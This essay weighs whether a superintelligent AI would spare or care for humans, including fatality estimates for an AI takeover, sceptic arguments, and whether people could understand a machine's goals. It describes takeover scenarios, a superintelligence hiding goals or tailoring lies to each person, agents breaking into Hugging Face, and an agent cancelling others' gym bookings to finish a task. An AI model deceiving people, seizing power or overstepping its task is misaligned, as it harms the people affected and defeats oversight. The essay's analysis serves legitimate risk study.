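In 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, argued that we might need surprisingly little concern from a machine. He was replying to Soares, who had written that concern for other kinds of minds is part of our inheritance as humans and that we shouldn't expect machines to acquire it automatically. Christiano accepted this but disputed the suggestion, which he had also seen in Yudkowsky's writing, that a machine would care so little about us that it would use our atoms for something else.

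Christiano defined "kindness" as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on giving weaker creatures what they want. He thought humans collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources this way, and that a trillionth might be enough to spare us. Anyone confident that a machine would fall short must therefore think it would be at least a million times less kind than people. Christiano thought this confidence was unjustified, because minds tend to have many jumbled preferences and training would hardly ever penalise a trace of kindness. He allowed that the arguments against kindness in machines might lower its probability to about 50% or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero.

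Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to many accidents in our history, such as our need to trade favours, our habit of understanding others through empathy, and the influence of religion. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion, that if ten different things can make a mind kinder, other minds are likely to have some of them, or different ones of their own. Companies also train AI systems to imitate people and to appear kind. He saw real force in the counterargument that evolution had little time to remove our kindness after we became very intelligent, while companies will keep training machines after they become intelligent. But that training would remove kindness only if kindness made the machines do worse in it.

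Soares replied that people aren't kind in the way Christiano meant. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into beings who understood friendship. He would refuse because he preferred that second use of the money, not because $5 was too much.

Suppose a machine values everything it could do with all its resources at 1, and values leaving humans as they are at a billionth. If sparing us meant giving up a trillionth, it would gain a thousand times more than it lost. But if it valued a redesigned version of humanity at two billionths and couldn't have both, it would redesign us. It would do so even if it cared a million times more about us, as long as it still preferred the redesigned version.

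Christiano answered that most people trying to help another creature would ask what it wanted, learn that it did not want to be murdered, and try something else. He thought Soares was describing an unusual, utilitarian person. Soares said he was worried about a more gradual process, in which a machine might grant people's wishes one at a time, and they might approve of every step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. A teenager with enough power could permanently commit to a foolish philosophy in this way.

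Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, thought that a kind machine might, on reflection, decide it had no reason to favour beings who happened to exist over better ones it could create. Christiano replied that most people wouldn't reach that conclusion however long they thought about it. He seems right about people, but this is weaker evidence about a machine that has learned only a rough imitation of their kindness.

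Another commenter asked why a machine that picked up a trace of human kindness wouldn't also pick up a trace of cruelty. Christiano conceded that a machine might well care about what happens to us in ways that conflict with what we want. He had said from the start that he was arguing only against complete indifference. He thought spite less likely in machines than in humans, because it is hard to see how spite would help them in training. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

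Soares also changed his view slightly. He came to think there was at least a 1-in-1,000 chance that a misaligned machine would keep people alive and change them into something it preferred, though he still expected everyone to die. The exchange makes the claim that a machine would be perfectly indifferent look overconfident, but it does little to show that we would like the results if a machine did care about us.

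### How many people would die?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt's best guess is that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He counts as death any change made to someone without their informed consent if they would consider it as bad as dying or if it would turn them into an extremely different person.

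Most of Greenblatt's calculation concerns people who die because machines expand their industry. Sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, and he thinks the machines would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the machines would have at least a small motive to spare people, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70% that a small motive exists and is enough.

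The motive could fail because the machines were impatient, were competing too hard to slow down, or never got round to acting on it. People and organisations rarely do small things unrelated to their other work, even when those things would take little effort and they would quite like to do them. A machine with a very weak motive might also destroy the biosphere and keep humans alive in a shelter.

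After allowing for the chance that machines care about us a great deal, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance of extinction. He adds a 4% chance that machines deliberately wipe us out, or do something equally bad to us, because they have preferences about humans, and a 5% chance that we die out in the takeover itself. The chances of extinction or something equally bad add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points to the expected share of people killed and brings the total to about half.

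A reader replied that he couldn't put the chance that the machine would care about us even a little above 10–15%. He put the chance of concern that came from training at only 1%, because he thought any training good enough to produce real care would probably have prevented the takeover. Using 12% instead of 85%, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from about 70% to about 10%.

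As the reader's objection shows, we can't estimate how often machines would care about people and apply that figure to takeovers, because a takeover is itself evidence that training went wrong. Greenblatt's 85% also includes machines that spare us in the hope that aliens or other distant parties will reward them, and he doesn't say how much of it comes from care. The final figures therefore depend heavily on a number nobody has much evidence for.

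Other critics think it less likely that only some people would die. They argue that if the oceans started to boil, people would fight back, which would give the machines a reason to kill the rest. That seems likely if people can still threaten the machines, but less so if the takeover has already left people helpless.

To find the chance that a particular person would die in a takeover, we multiply the chance of a takeover by the chance of dying if one happens:

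P(death from takeover) = P(takeover) × P(death given takeover)

On Greenblatt's figures, this gives:

| Chance of takeover | Chance that a given person dies | Chance of extinction | Chance of takeover without extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 3.75% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Two people could therefore both give a 5% chance of extinction but have very different views of machines. One might think machines have a 5% chance of taking over and would then kill everyone, while the other might think they have a 20% chance of taking over and would usually leave survivors. The second person has more reason to worry about humans losing influence and to ask what life under the machines would be like.

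### What the optimists expect

People who expect great benefits from AI don't usually argue that a machine would care about us of its own accord. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines AI systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with millions of copies working at many times human speed. He thinks they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, which would prevent or cure nearly all infectious disease and most cancer, and might double the human lifespan. In his most hopeful scenario, developing economies would grow by 20% a year.

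He thinks some obstacles would remain even with very intelligent machines. Cells would still take time to grow, clinical trials would take time to run, and people may refuse to use what the machines invent. In a 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he considers what could prevent this future, including machines that turn against people. He rejects the argument that they would inevitably seek power, because he thinks present models have something more like complicated human personalities than a single goal. But he also thinks such personalities could go wrong, so people have to work to make machines that care about them.

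Altman described a similar future in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), ten years after warning that superhuman machines might wipe us out. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become extremely abundant in the 2030s, and that people would quickly get used to each new wonder. He expected people to keep finding things to do for one another, because humans care about other humans and not very much about machines. His plan was to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The plan therefore assumes that alignment, the main point in dispute, will be solved.

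Many of these benefits don't require a superintelligence. People eradicated smallpox in the 1970s with a vaccine and a lot of organisation, and many children who die of infections today don't get treatments that already exist. Specialised AI tools can help design drugs without being able to run a country. Reversing ageing might require much better science than humans can manage, but nobody knows how much better. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of experiments on living bodies.

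The best reason not to settle for tools is speed. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence ended all these deaths ten years sooner, it would save about 600 million people, or roughly 7% of those now alive. Saving them would justify at most a 7% chance of killing everybody. If a takeover would kill half of us, as Greenblatt estimates, the highest acceptable chance of a takeover would be about 15%. It would be lower if we also counted future generations.

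The optimists are also vague about how humans would live alongside machines once disease and poverty were gone. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like.

### Would we want to be pets?

Amodei took his title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, in which machines free people from work and watch over them while they live among the other animals. Readers disagree about whether Brautigan meant it seriously. A superintelligence that loved us might keep us as we keep pets, giving us plenty of food and excellent medicine and keeping dangerous objects out of our reach.

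Whether this would be beneficial depends partly on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, a pet's life could be better than any that humans have had. If it matters that people get what they want, the answer depends on whether they want to be pets, and a machine could change what they want. Greenblatt counts rewiring everybody's brain to approve of the machine as a form of death. Forethought points out that pursuing either view would at first involve much the same things, such as improving people's health, but that the results would differ if someone had the power to pursue either to the limit. The life with the most pleasure might be an unchanging state of bliss with hardly any desires. A machine that cared deeply about us could therefore do us great harm if it were wrong about what makes a life go well.

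Pets also show that an owner's affection doesn't guarantee an animal's health or freedom. People love pugs, but have bred them to have faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Owners decide whether their dogs have puppies, and sometimes when the dogs die. Living like animals in a wildlife reserve would be better for us than living like pets, since we could run our own affairs, but the machine would still set the boundaries.

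Most people already have almost no influence over world events, and many would give up what little they have for a long and healthy life, so it is hard to insist that any future without human control would be a catastrophe. But people can now sometimes remove bad rulers, or at least outlive them. If a superintelligence misunderstood what was good for us and wouldn't listen, we would have no way to correct it, and the mistake could last as long as the machine. Comfortable captivity could still be much better than extinction, and for some people better than their present lives. But it would count as coexistence only if people could accept it without the machine first changing what they were willing to accept.

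## The case that no such gap will open

The four positions so far all assume that a machine could one day exceed us roughly as far as we exceed ants. Sceptics deny this for three reasons, which are often confused even though someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two. Some think intelligence is a collection of many abilities, so there is no single scale on which a machine could rank that far above us. Some think AI will change the world no faster than earlier technologies did, because people are slow to adopt new things and because prediction and control have limits. Others think AI systems are tools, or parts of larger systems that include people, and not a rival species.

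### Many abilities instead of one scale

In an April 2017 essay on his website, The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that people wrongly picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom and machines about to climb past us. If it were a ladder, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on it, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly expects many kinds of machine mind, each better than us at some things but none better at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. He also asks why we assume that the limit of intelligence is as far above us as we are above an ant, when it might be close to us. He concedes that he could be wrong, and that the chance of a superhuman AI is greater than zero.

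*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), gives a more technical version. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best on every possible problem. A system that spreads limited energy over endless tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist should beat it. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins so well because its makers designed it for that task.

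Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The physicist David Deutsch holds a similar view about what people can understand. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They even doubt that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess, because although he may be the best human player ever, it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him.

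The chess example counts against Kelly's suggestion that we might be near the limit. If people are good at only a few of the things a mind could do, machines have a lot of room to surpass us. Trade-offs don't prevent this either, because a machine can have more resources. If it had a thousand times what a person brings to a task and split that equally among a hundred tasks, it would still have ten times as much as the person for each. The theorem also covers every possible problem, including ones with no pattern to learn, while people care about far fewer.

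If a machine beat us at every ability, it would be ahead however we weighed the abilities, so we could say it had surpassed us without a single scale. A group of specialist programs could also surpass us this way if other software passed each job to the right one. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want the field to aim for a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do. They decline to call it general, but it would be very close to a superintelligence.

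Kelly is right that nobody can measure a gap as big as the one between humans and ants, and that a machine could be far ahead of us in some ways and behind us in others. But being ahead in one way may not protect us much, just as a squirrel's better memory for acorns doesn't stop people from cutting down the woods.

### What machines did in 2026

Some 2026 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that machines will only ever be narrow specialists. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps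 in view. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison.

The same model also did well at mathematics. In July 2025, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems in a test run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra had scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch had corrected and shortened the test in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

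Another sceptical argument is that language models will fail at long tasks because they write one piece of text after another and their errors build up. LeCun has expressed this with a simple formula. If each step has a chance e of going wrong and the model can't repair its mistakes, the chance of getting n steps right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per step, the model would complete 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

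METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from May 2026, gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about 270 times as long. For LeCun's formula to account for this, the error rate per minute of work would have to be about 270 times lower. It seems more likely that newer models also notice and repair some of their mistakes, which the formula assumes they can't do.

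METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% success rate would also be too low for most jobs, and a test with clear scoring leaves out much of what makes real work difficult.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software themselves, still do worse when somebody has to judge the quality of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", but more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

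These results weaken the claim that one system can't be good at many kinds of thinking, and they make it hard to believe that humans are near the limit in mathematics. They don't rule out LeCun's more specific view that language models are a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that this view led him to leave Meta to build "world models", which are meant to represent how their surroundings work and predict what will happen next. In a September lecture in Paris, covered in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said that language models were not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. The article attributes this to their lack of understanding of the physical world, which none of the tests above measures.

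But LeCun also told his audience that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge eventually, though not in the next three years. He therefore agrees with the pessimists that the gap can open, but disagrees about when it will and what kind of machine will open it. If he is right about language models, the danger may come instead from the kind of machine he is trying to build.

### Slow effects

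In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" although both transformed society. Their argument doesn't require AI to stop improving. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter of the same name, they explain that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, and that a lot has to happen first. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list the stages with examples: somebody invents the language model, somebody turns it into a product such as a code editor, individuals start making simple apps with it, and eventually people and institutions reorganise what they do around it.

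Any of these stages can take a long time. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to produce a superintelligence, because a better design wouldn't remove obstacles outside the machine.

They say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, so the test scores can't refute it. Economic evidence is more relevant, and much of it supports them. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

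Some impressive demonstrations also depend on more human work than they seem to. Google said in May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't said clearly what counted as human intervention. They accept that agents can now work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no help. But a paper they co-wrote, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

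Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions about ability. They said AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interests, so this result doesn't refute the prediction about persuasion, but it makes the prediction seem less likely to hold.

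oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to see very far ahead. They say that they don't know what would come after the advanced AI they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers.

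Slow adoption is also much less reassuring about safety than about jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their answer to misuse is resilience, spreading many defences across society so that no single failure is fatal. They also think people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. But a machine acting against its makers' wishes would be more like an attacker than like a hospital buying new software, and the people defending against it would often have to wait for approval that it didn't need.

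### Tools, teams and rivals

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks the idea of a rival species comes from science fiction. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026, he argues that computers have only the goals people give them. He expects that a superintelligence would wait for instructions, and that anything it did that its users didn't intend would be a bug. He also thinks improvement always reaches a limit. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to a tenth of a second, but can't make the page arrive before anyone asks for it.

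The browser in this example becomes a hundred times faster before the limit matters. A limit on intelligence would protect us only if it were close to our own level, and Kaplan gives no reason to think it is. His "bug" is what other writers call misalignment, and it is equally harmful under either name. A company that wants a machine to earn money will probably let it act without waiting for instructions.

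LeCun says something similar about the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that such agents are "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the fault lies with badly designed containment. That may be a good reason to blame the company responsible for the containment, but an obedient agent can still harm those its instructions don't take into account. The engineer in Hawking's example was also doing what his employers had asked when he flooded the anthill.

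Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk in which he said that corporations, democracies and religions can do things that no individual can. He sees AI as another way to extend relationships between people. He warned that machines separated from people become less useful, and that they become dangerous because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable.

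This is a good description of most AI in use today, but it is partly a recommendation about how to build AI, and companies might not follow it. A corporation has to consider people because it can't run without workers, but that reason gets weaker as machines do more of the work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the exact figure is doubtful because Anthropic's own models made the ratings. But a system of people and machines can become mostly machine without anyone deciding that it should.

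### Danger without a vast gap

According to Alliancy, LeCun thinks only an intelligence superior to ours could pose the dangers Amodei warns of. This is true if the danger is that a machine outthinks us at everything. But a virus can kill millions of people without any intelligence, and a machine could be dangerous with a much smaller advantage over us than we have over ants.

A machine might surpass humans through speed alone. If it were no cleverer than a good engineer but a hundred times faster, it would do a working day's thinking in about five minutes. A company that ran 100,000 copies would have the equivalent of ten million engineers who didn't need to sleep. The copies would still have to wait for experiments and deliveries, as Kelly points out, but many kinds of harm don't require either.

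One superior skill might also be enough for a system to do a great deal of damage, even if it failed at other tasks, such as running a shop. Kaplan doubts the report that Mythos found more than 10,000 severe software flaws within hours, but he accepts that AI can search for flaws at "superhuman speeds". He adds that the same system could probably fix them almost as quickly. But the fixes only help once people install them, and Narayanan and Kapoor have explained why organisations take so long to change.

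Smaller harms already happen without a large gap. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) mention an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings. Most people could have thought of that plan, but would have seen why they shouldn't carry it out.

The ant comparison is therefore a poor guide to when the danger begins. The danger depends on whether machines can beat us in some contest where losing would be disastrous, but the comparison suggests that we are safe until they are vastly cleverer than us. It also leaves out dependence. People may rely on machines to run power grids and hospitals long before the machines are superintelligent, whereas ants have never needed us to run their nests.

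A smaller gap would still improve our chances. We would be more likely to notice what the machines were doing and to have something they needed, and we could use other machines of similar ability to defend ourselves. Ants can do none of this, so their helplessness isn't evidence that we would lose to machines that were dangerous because of their speed, their numbers or a single skill.

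## Could humans understand what it wants?

Opacity, the claim that we could not understand what a superintelligence was trying to do, could mean three things. We might not understand the methods it uses to get what it wants. We might lack the concepts it uses, as ants lack any concept of electricity. Or we might be unable to understand its final goal.

A goal can be much easier to understand than the methods and concepts used to achieve it. People build hydroelectric dams partly to keep warm in winter. Ants seek warmth too, so this purpose may be the only thing about a dam that could make sense to an ant. Similarly, if a machine wanted only paperclips, we would understand that goal even if the machine made them using physics nobody has discovered and we couldn't see why it wanted them.

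An incomprehensible goal is also different from a hidden one. If a machine concealed an ordinary goal such as making money, we could in principle discover it. But we would not understand a goal we had no concepts for, even if the machine described it honestly.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Anyone who could predict every move of the chess program Stockfish could play as well as Stockfish by making those moves. Weaker players therefore can't predict its moves, but they can predict that it will beat them. Under the standard Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

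1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win worth 1 and a draw worth 1/2. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives about 0.99. As the gap widens, the stronger player's moves get harder to foresee and the result gets easier.

But this prediction depends on knowing that Stockfish is trying to win. If somebody had secretly built it to lose, its skill would make the opposite result just as likely. We are trying to find out what a superintelligence wants, so the chess example is reassuring only if we already know its goal.

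We might try to infer the machine's goal from its behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2017 that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the goal. A brilliant player who wants to win would make exactly the same moves as a player who wants to lose but always picks the worst move for that purpose. We also have to assume something about how well an agent's actions serve its goals. Assuming that they serve them well is safer for a superintelligence than for a person, because a superintelligence would presumably be good at getting what it wanted.

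Instrumental convergence is a bigger problem, because machines with very different final goals might behave alike for years. We might not learn a machine's final goal until it is strong enough to pursue that goal openly.

### The case for a permanent barrier

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, wrote in 1983 that the world would pass far beyond our understanding once we had created intelligences greater than our own. He had run into this problem as a writer. After writing a story about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence, he wanted to write one about a human with the same enhancement, but the editor John W. Campbell told him that no one could write that story. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge described other writers encountering "an opaque wall across the future".

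This is a convincing argument that humans couldn't predict what a superior mind would do. But a novelist has to invent what such a mind would do, which is harder than understanding it afterwards. Most chess players can follow a grandmaster's best game with good notes, even though they could never come up with it themselves.

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that humans would be unable to fully understand some of a superintelligence's decisions, even with explanations. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it. In his example, a neural network weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. The applicant learns nothing useful if the bank lists all hundred facts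 and their weights, but an explanation that mentions only the two most important leaves out 98 others that might have changed the result.

He supports this with several arguments from mathematics. One is that a useful explanation has to be shorter than a full description of the machine and its data, but no method can shorten every message without losing information. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so at least one of the eight can't have its own shorter string. But the strings that can't be compressed are those without a pattern, and decisions that serve a goal tend to have a pattern.

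Another argument uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy matches decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. This seems wrong, because a machine reaches each decision in a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps is a complete account of how it got there. Gödel's theorem might rule out a proof that the decision was the best one, but then the machine wouldn't have that proof either. Yampolskiy also says that his matching need not preserve what the decisions are about.

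He also expects that humans couldn't understand any concept that would take an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ ranks people against each other and doesn't measure how hard an idea is. People also work in groups and write things down, so what one person can hold in mind is a poor guide to what humans can understand.

The demand for 100% accuracy is the easiest part of Yampolskiy's argument to challenge, because people can't meet it either. He points out that most of us can't explain how we recognise a face, and that we often make up reasons for our actions afterwards. We still understand each other well enough to live together. An applicant who learns that the bank refused her mainly because of her debts has learned something useful, even though 98 other facts also counted a little.

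Yampolskiy's more worrying point is that a superintelligence would choose how to simplify its explanations for us. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from might hear about a seed and an egg, while a younger child might hear about a stork. Both answers suit the listener, but only the first is roughly true, and neither child can tell whether their answer is true. Yampolskiy expects that a superintelligence could similarly tailor convincing lies to each person who asked.

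### The case against one

David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans could understand anything a superhuman machine could. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, if it has enough time and memory, and he thinks human brains are general in this sense. If a superior mind differed from ours only in speed and memory, we could make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. He therefore rejects the comparison with ants, because ants can't explain anything, while he thinks people can explain anything that has an explanation.

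Deutsch compares this to the history of numerals. The Roman system needed new symbols for larger and larger numbers, while the system we use now can represent any whole number with ten symbols. A small change made the system universal, and no later system could be more universal. He thinks a similar change happened when our ancestors became able to create explanations.

One difficulty is that people can follow every step of a process without understanding it. Yampolskiy notes that we could turn any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which a person could read without understanding it. Deutsch's view also requires that people can understand anything that has an explanation, which nobody has proved. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts that we could be at all confident of this. He notes that physicists have had quantum theory for a century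 and have made little progress towards an intuitive understanding of it. Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks he does understand quantum theory.

Even if Deutsch is right that nothing a machine did would be permanently beyond us, understanding takes time. Suppose we needed a year to understand what a machine worked out in a day. After ten years, we would understand its first ten days but have almost no idea what it was currently doing. In practice, this would be very like the situation Vinge described.

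### If ants had aligned us

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, uses the ant comparison to ask what we should want from a superintelligence that obeyed us. He supposes that ants had aligned humans with themselves, so that humans did what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts. He then invents seven short memoirs by these humans.

In the first scenario, humans work for ants, building bridges for their colonies and spearing anteaters. The ants have never wanted anything that requires science, so the humans have never developed any. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do, or even whether to do something, so they go on building bridges while the colonies collapse. A machine that did only the tasks we can describe would be equally useless against a danger beyond our ability to describe.

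The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and they get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. So they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the nests. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants before it is killed, which saddens the humans, but on average this maximises their satisfaction. Safety researchers often describe machines that exploit a badly chosen reward, usually in stories where we could have foreseen the problem. The ants couldn't have foreseen this one, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

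Another memoir describes humans who may study whatever they like but may only give the ants information. They learn to tell the ants where to find food and which way a predator is coming. But they can't explain infectious disease to the ants, so a fungus wipes out the colonies even though the humans understand it. Conitzer connects this with proposals such as Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", a system that would only answer questions. Letting the machine act, but only in ways we recognise, wouldn't solve the problem. Humans limited to actions that ants recognise could lead an infected ant away from the nest, but they couldn't make an antifungal drug.

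In the sixth memoir, humans may change anything except the ants' way of life, which is sacred. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and the ageing of the Sun. The ants stay on Earth in the same kind of anthill, unaware that other planets exist. They are very safe. They might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different anthills, but the rule prevents anyone from offering them the choice.

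The last memoir is by an engineer who builds spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up asking the ants what they want and now tries to infer it. After some controversy, it has decided that some ants should travel close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Ants that understood relativity would be very different creatures, so there may be no fact about what these ants would want if they understood it. Conitzer suspects that such a council would end up relying on its own view of what is good for ants. He thinks moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, would make this prospect more comfortable.

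Only the anteater farms clearly leave the ants worse off than if humans had never existed. In most of the other memoirs, the fungus would have killed the colonies anyway, and the ants miss out on help they could have had. Conitzer allows that some of these outcomes may not be so bad and that we might settle for one. So if a machine really were on our side, our lack of concepts would often deprive us of benefits without putting us in more danger. We would be in more danger if we let it act freely and also gave it a poor measure of success.

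Another difference between people and ants is that people can refer to things they don't understand. A person can ask a machine to protect us from diseases nobody has discovered, and to get our consent before it changes how we live. Similarly, a patient who knows nothing about surgery can tell a surgeon which risks she would accept. The machine would still have to decide what counted as a disease, or as consent, in situations we had never imagined. That would probably be manageable in medicine but much harder for something like redesigning our minds.

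Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers have weaker machines in mind, even when they talk about superintelligence. He describes five kinds of machine to which his problem doesn't apply, or applies less directly:

- A machine could surpass us in everything but only by a little, so that a talented person could almost reach its understanding of any one subject after a lifetime of study. Conitzer doubts that progress would stop so close to us, since humans appeared so recently.
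- A machine could have a few special abilities, such as speed or engineering skill, and still be worse than us in other ways. He finds this more realistic, and thinks such a machine could be deadly even if it couldn't keep itself running for more than a year.
- A machine could imitate people shallowly but so well that it was very effective, and its speed or its gradual effects on society could threaten us.
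- A machine could fall short of superintelligence but be able to build one. We would want to stop it or make sure it decided responsibly, but it would probably know little more than we do about how things look to a superintelligence.
- A machine could surpass us intellectually but have no access to what being human is like, as a scientist who had spent her life in a black-and-white room wouldn't know what seeing red is like. In this case people would know something that the machine needed to learn from them.

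People are likely to meet some of these machines before they meet anything like the one in his memoirs, if they ever do. We could still usefully tell most of these machines what we wanted.

### Teaching chess to grandmasters

Chess also offers a test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that its network still contained many concepts that human players use. A machine can therefore arrive at some of our ideas without learning from people, at least when it faces the same problem.

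Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for simple patterns that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that illustrated it, and if the pattern fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people.

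They then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions with no explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
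| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

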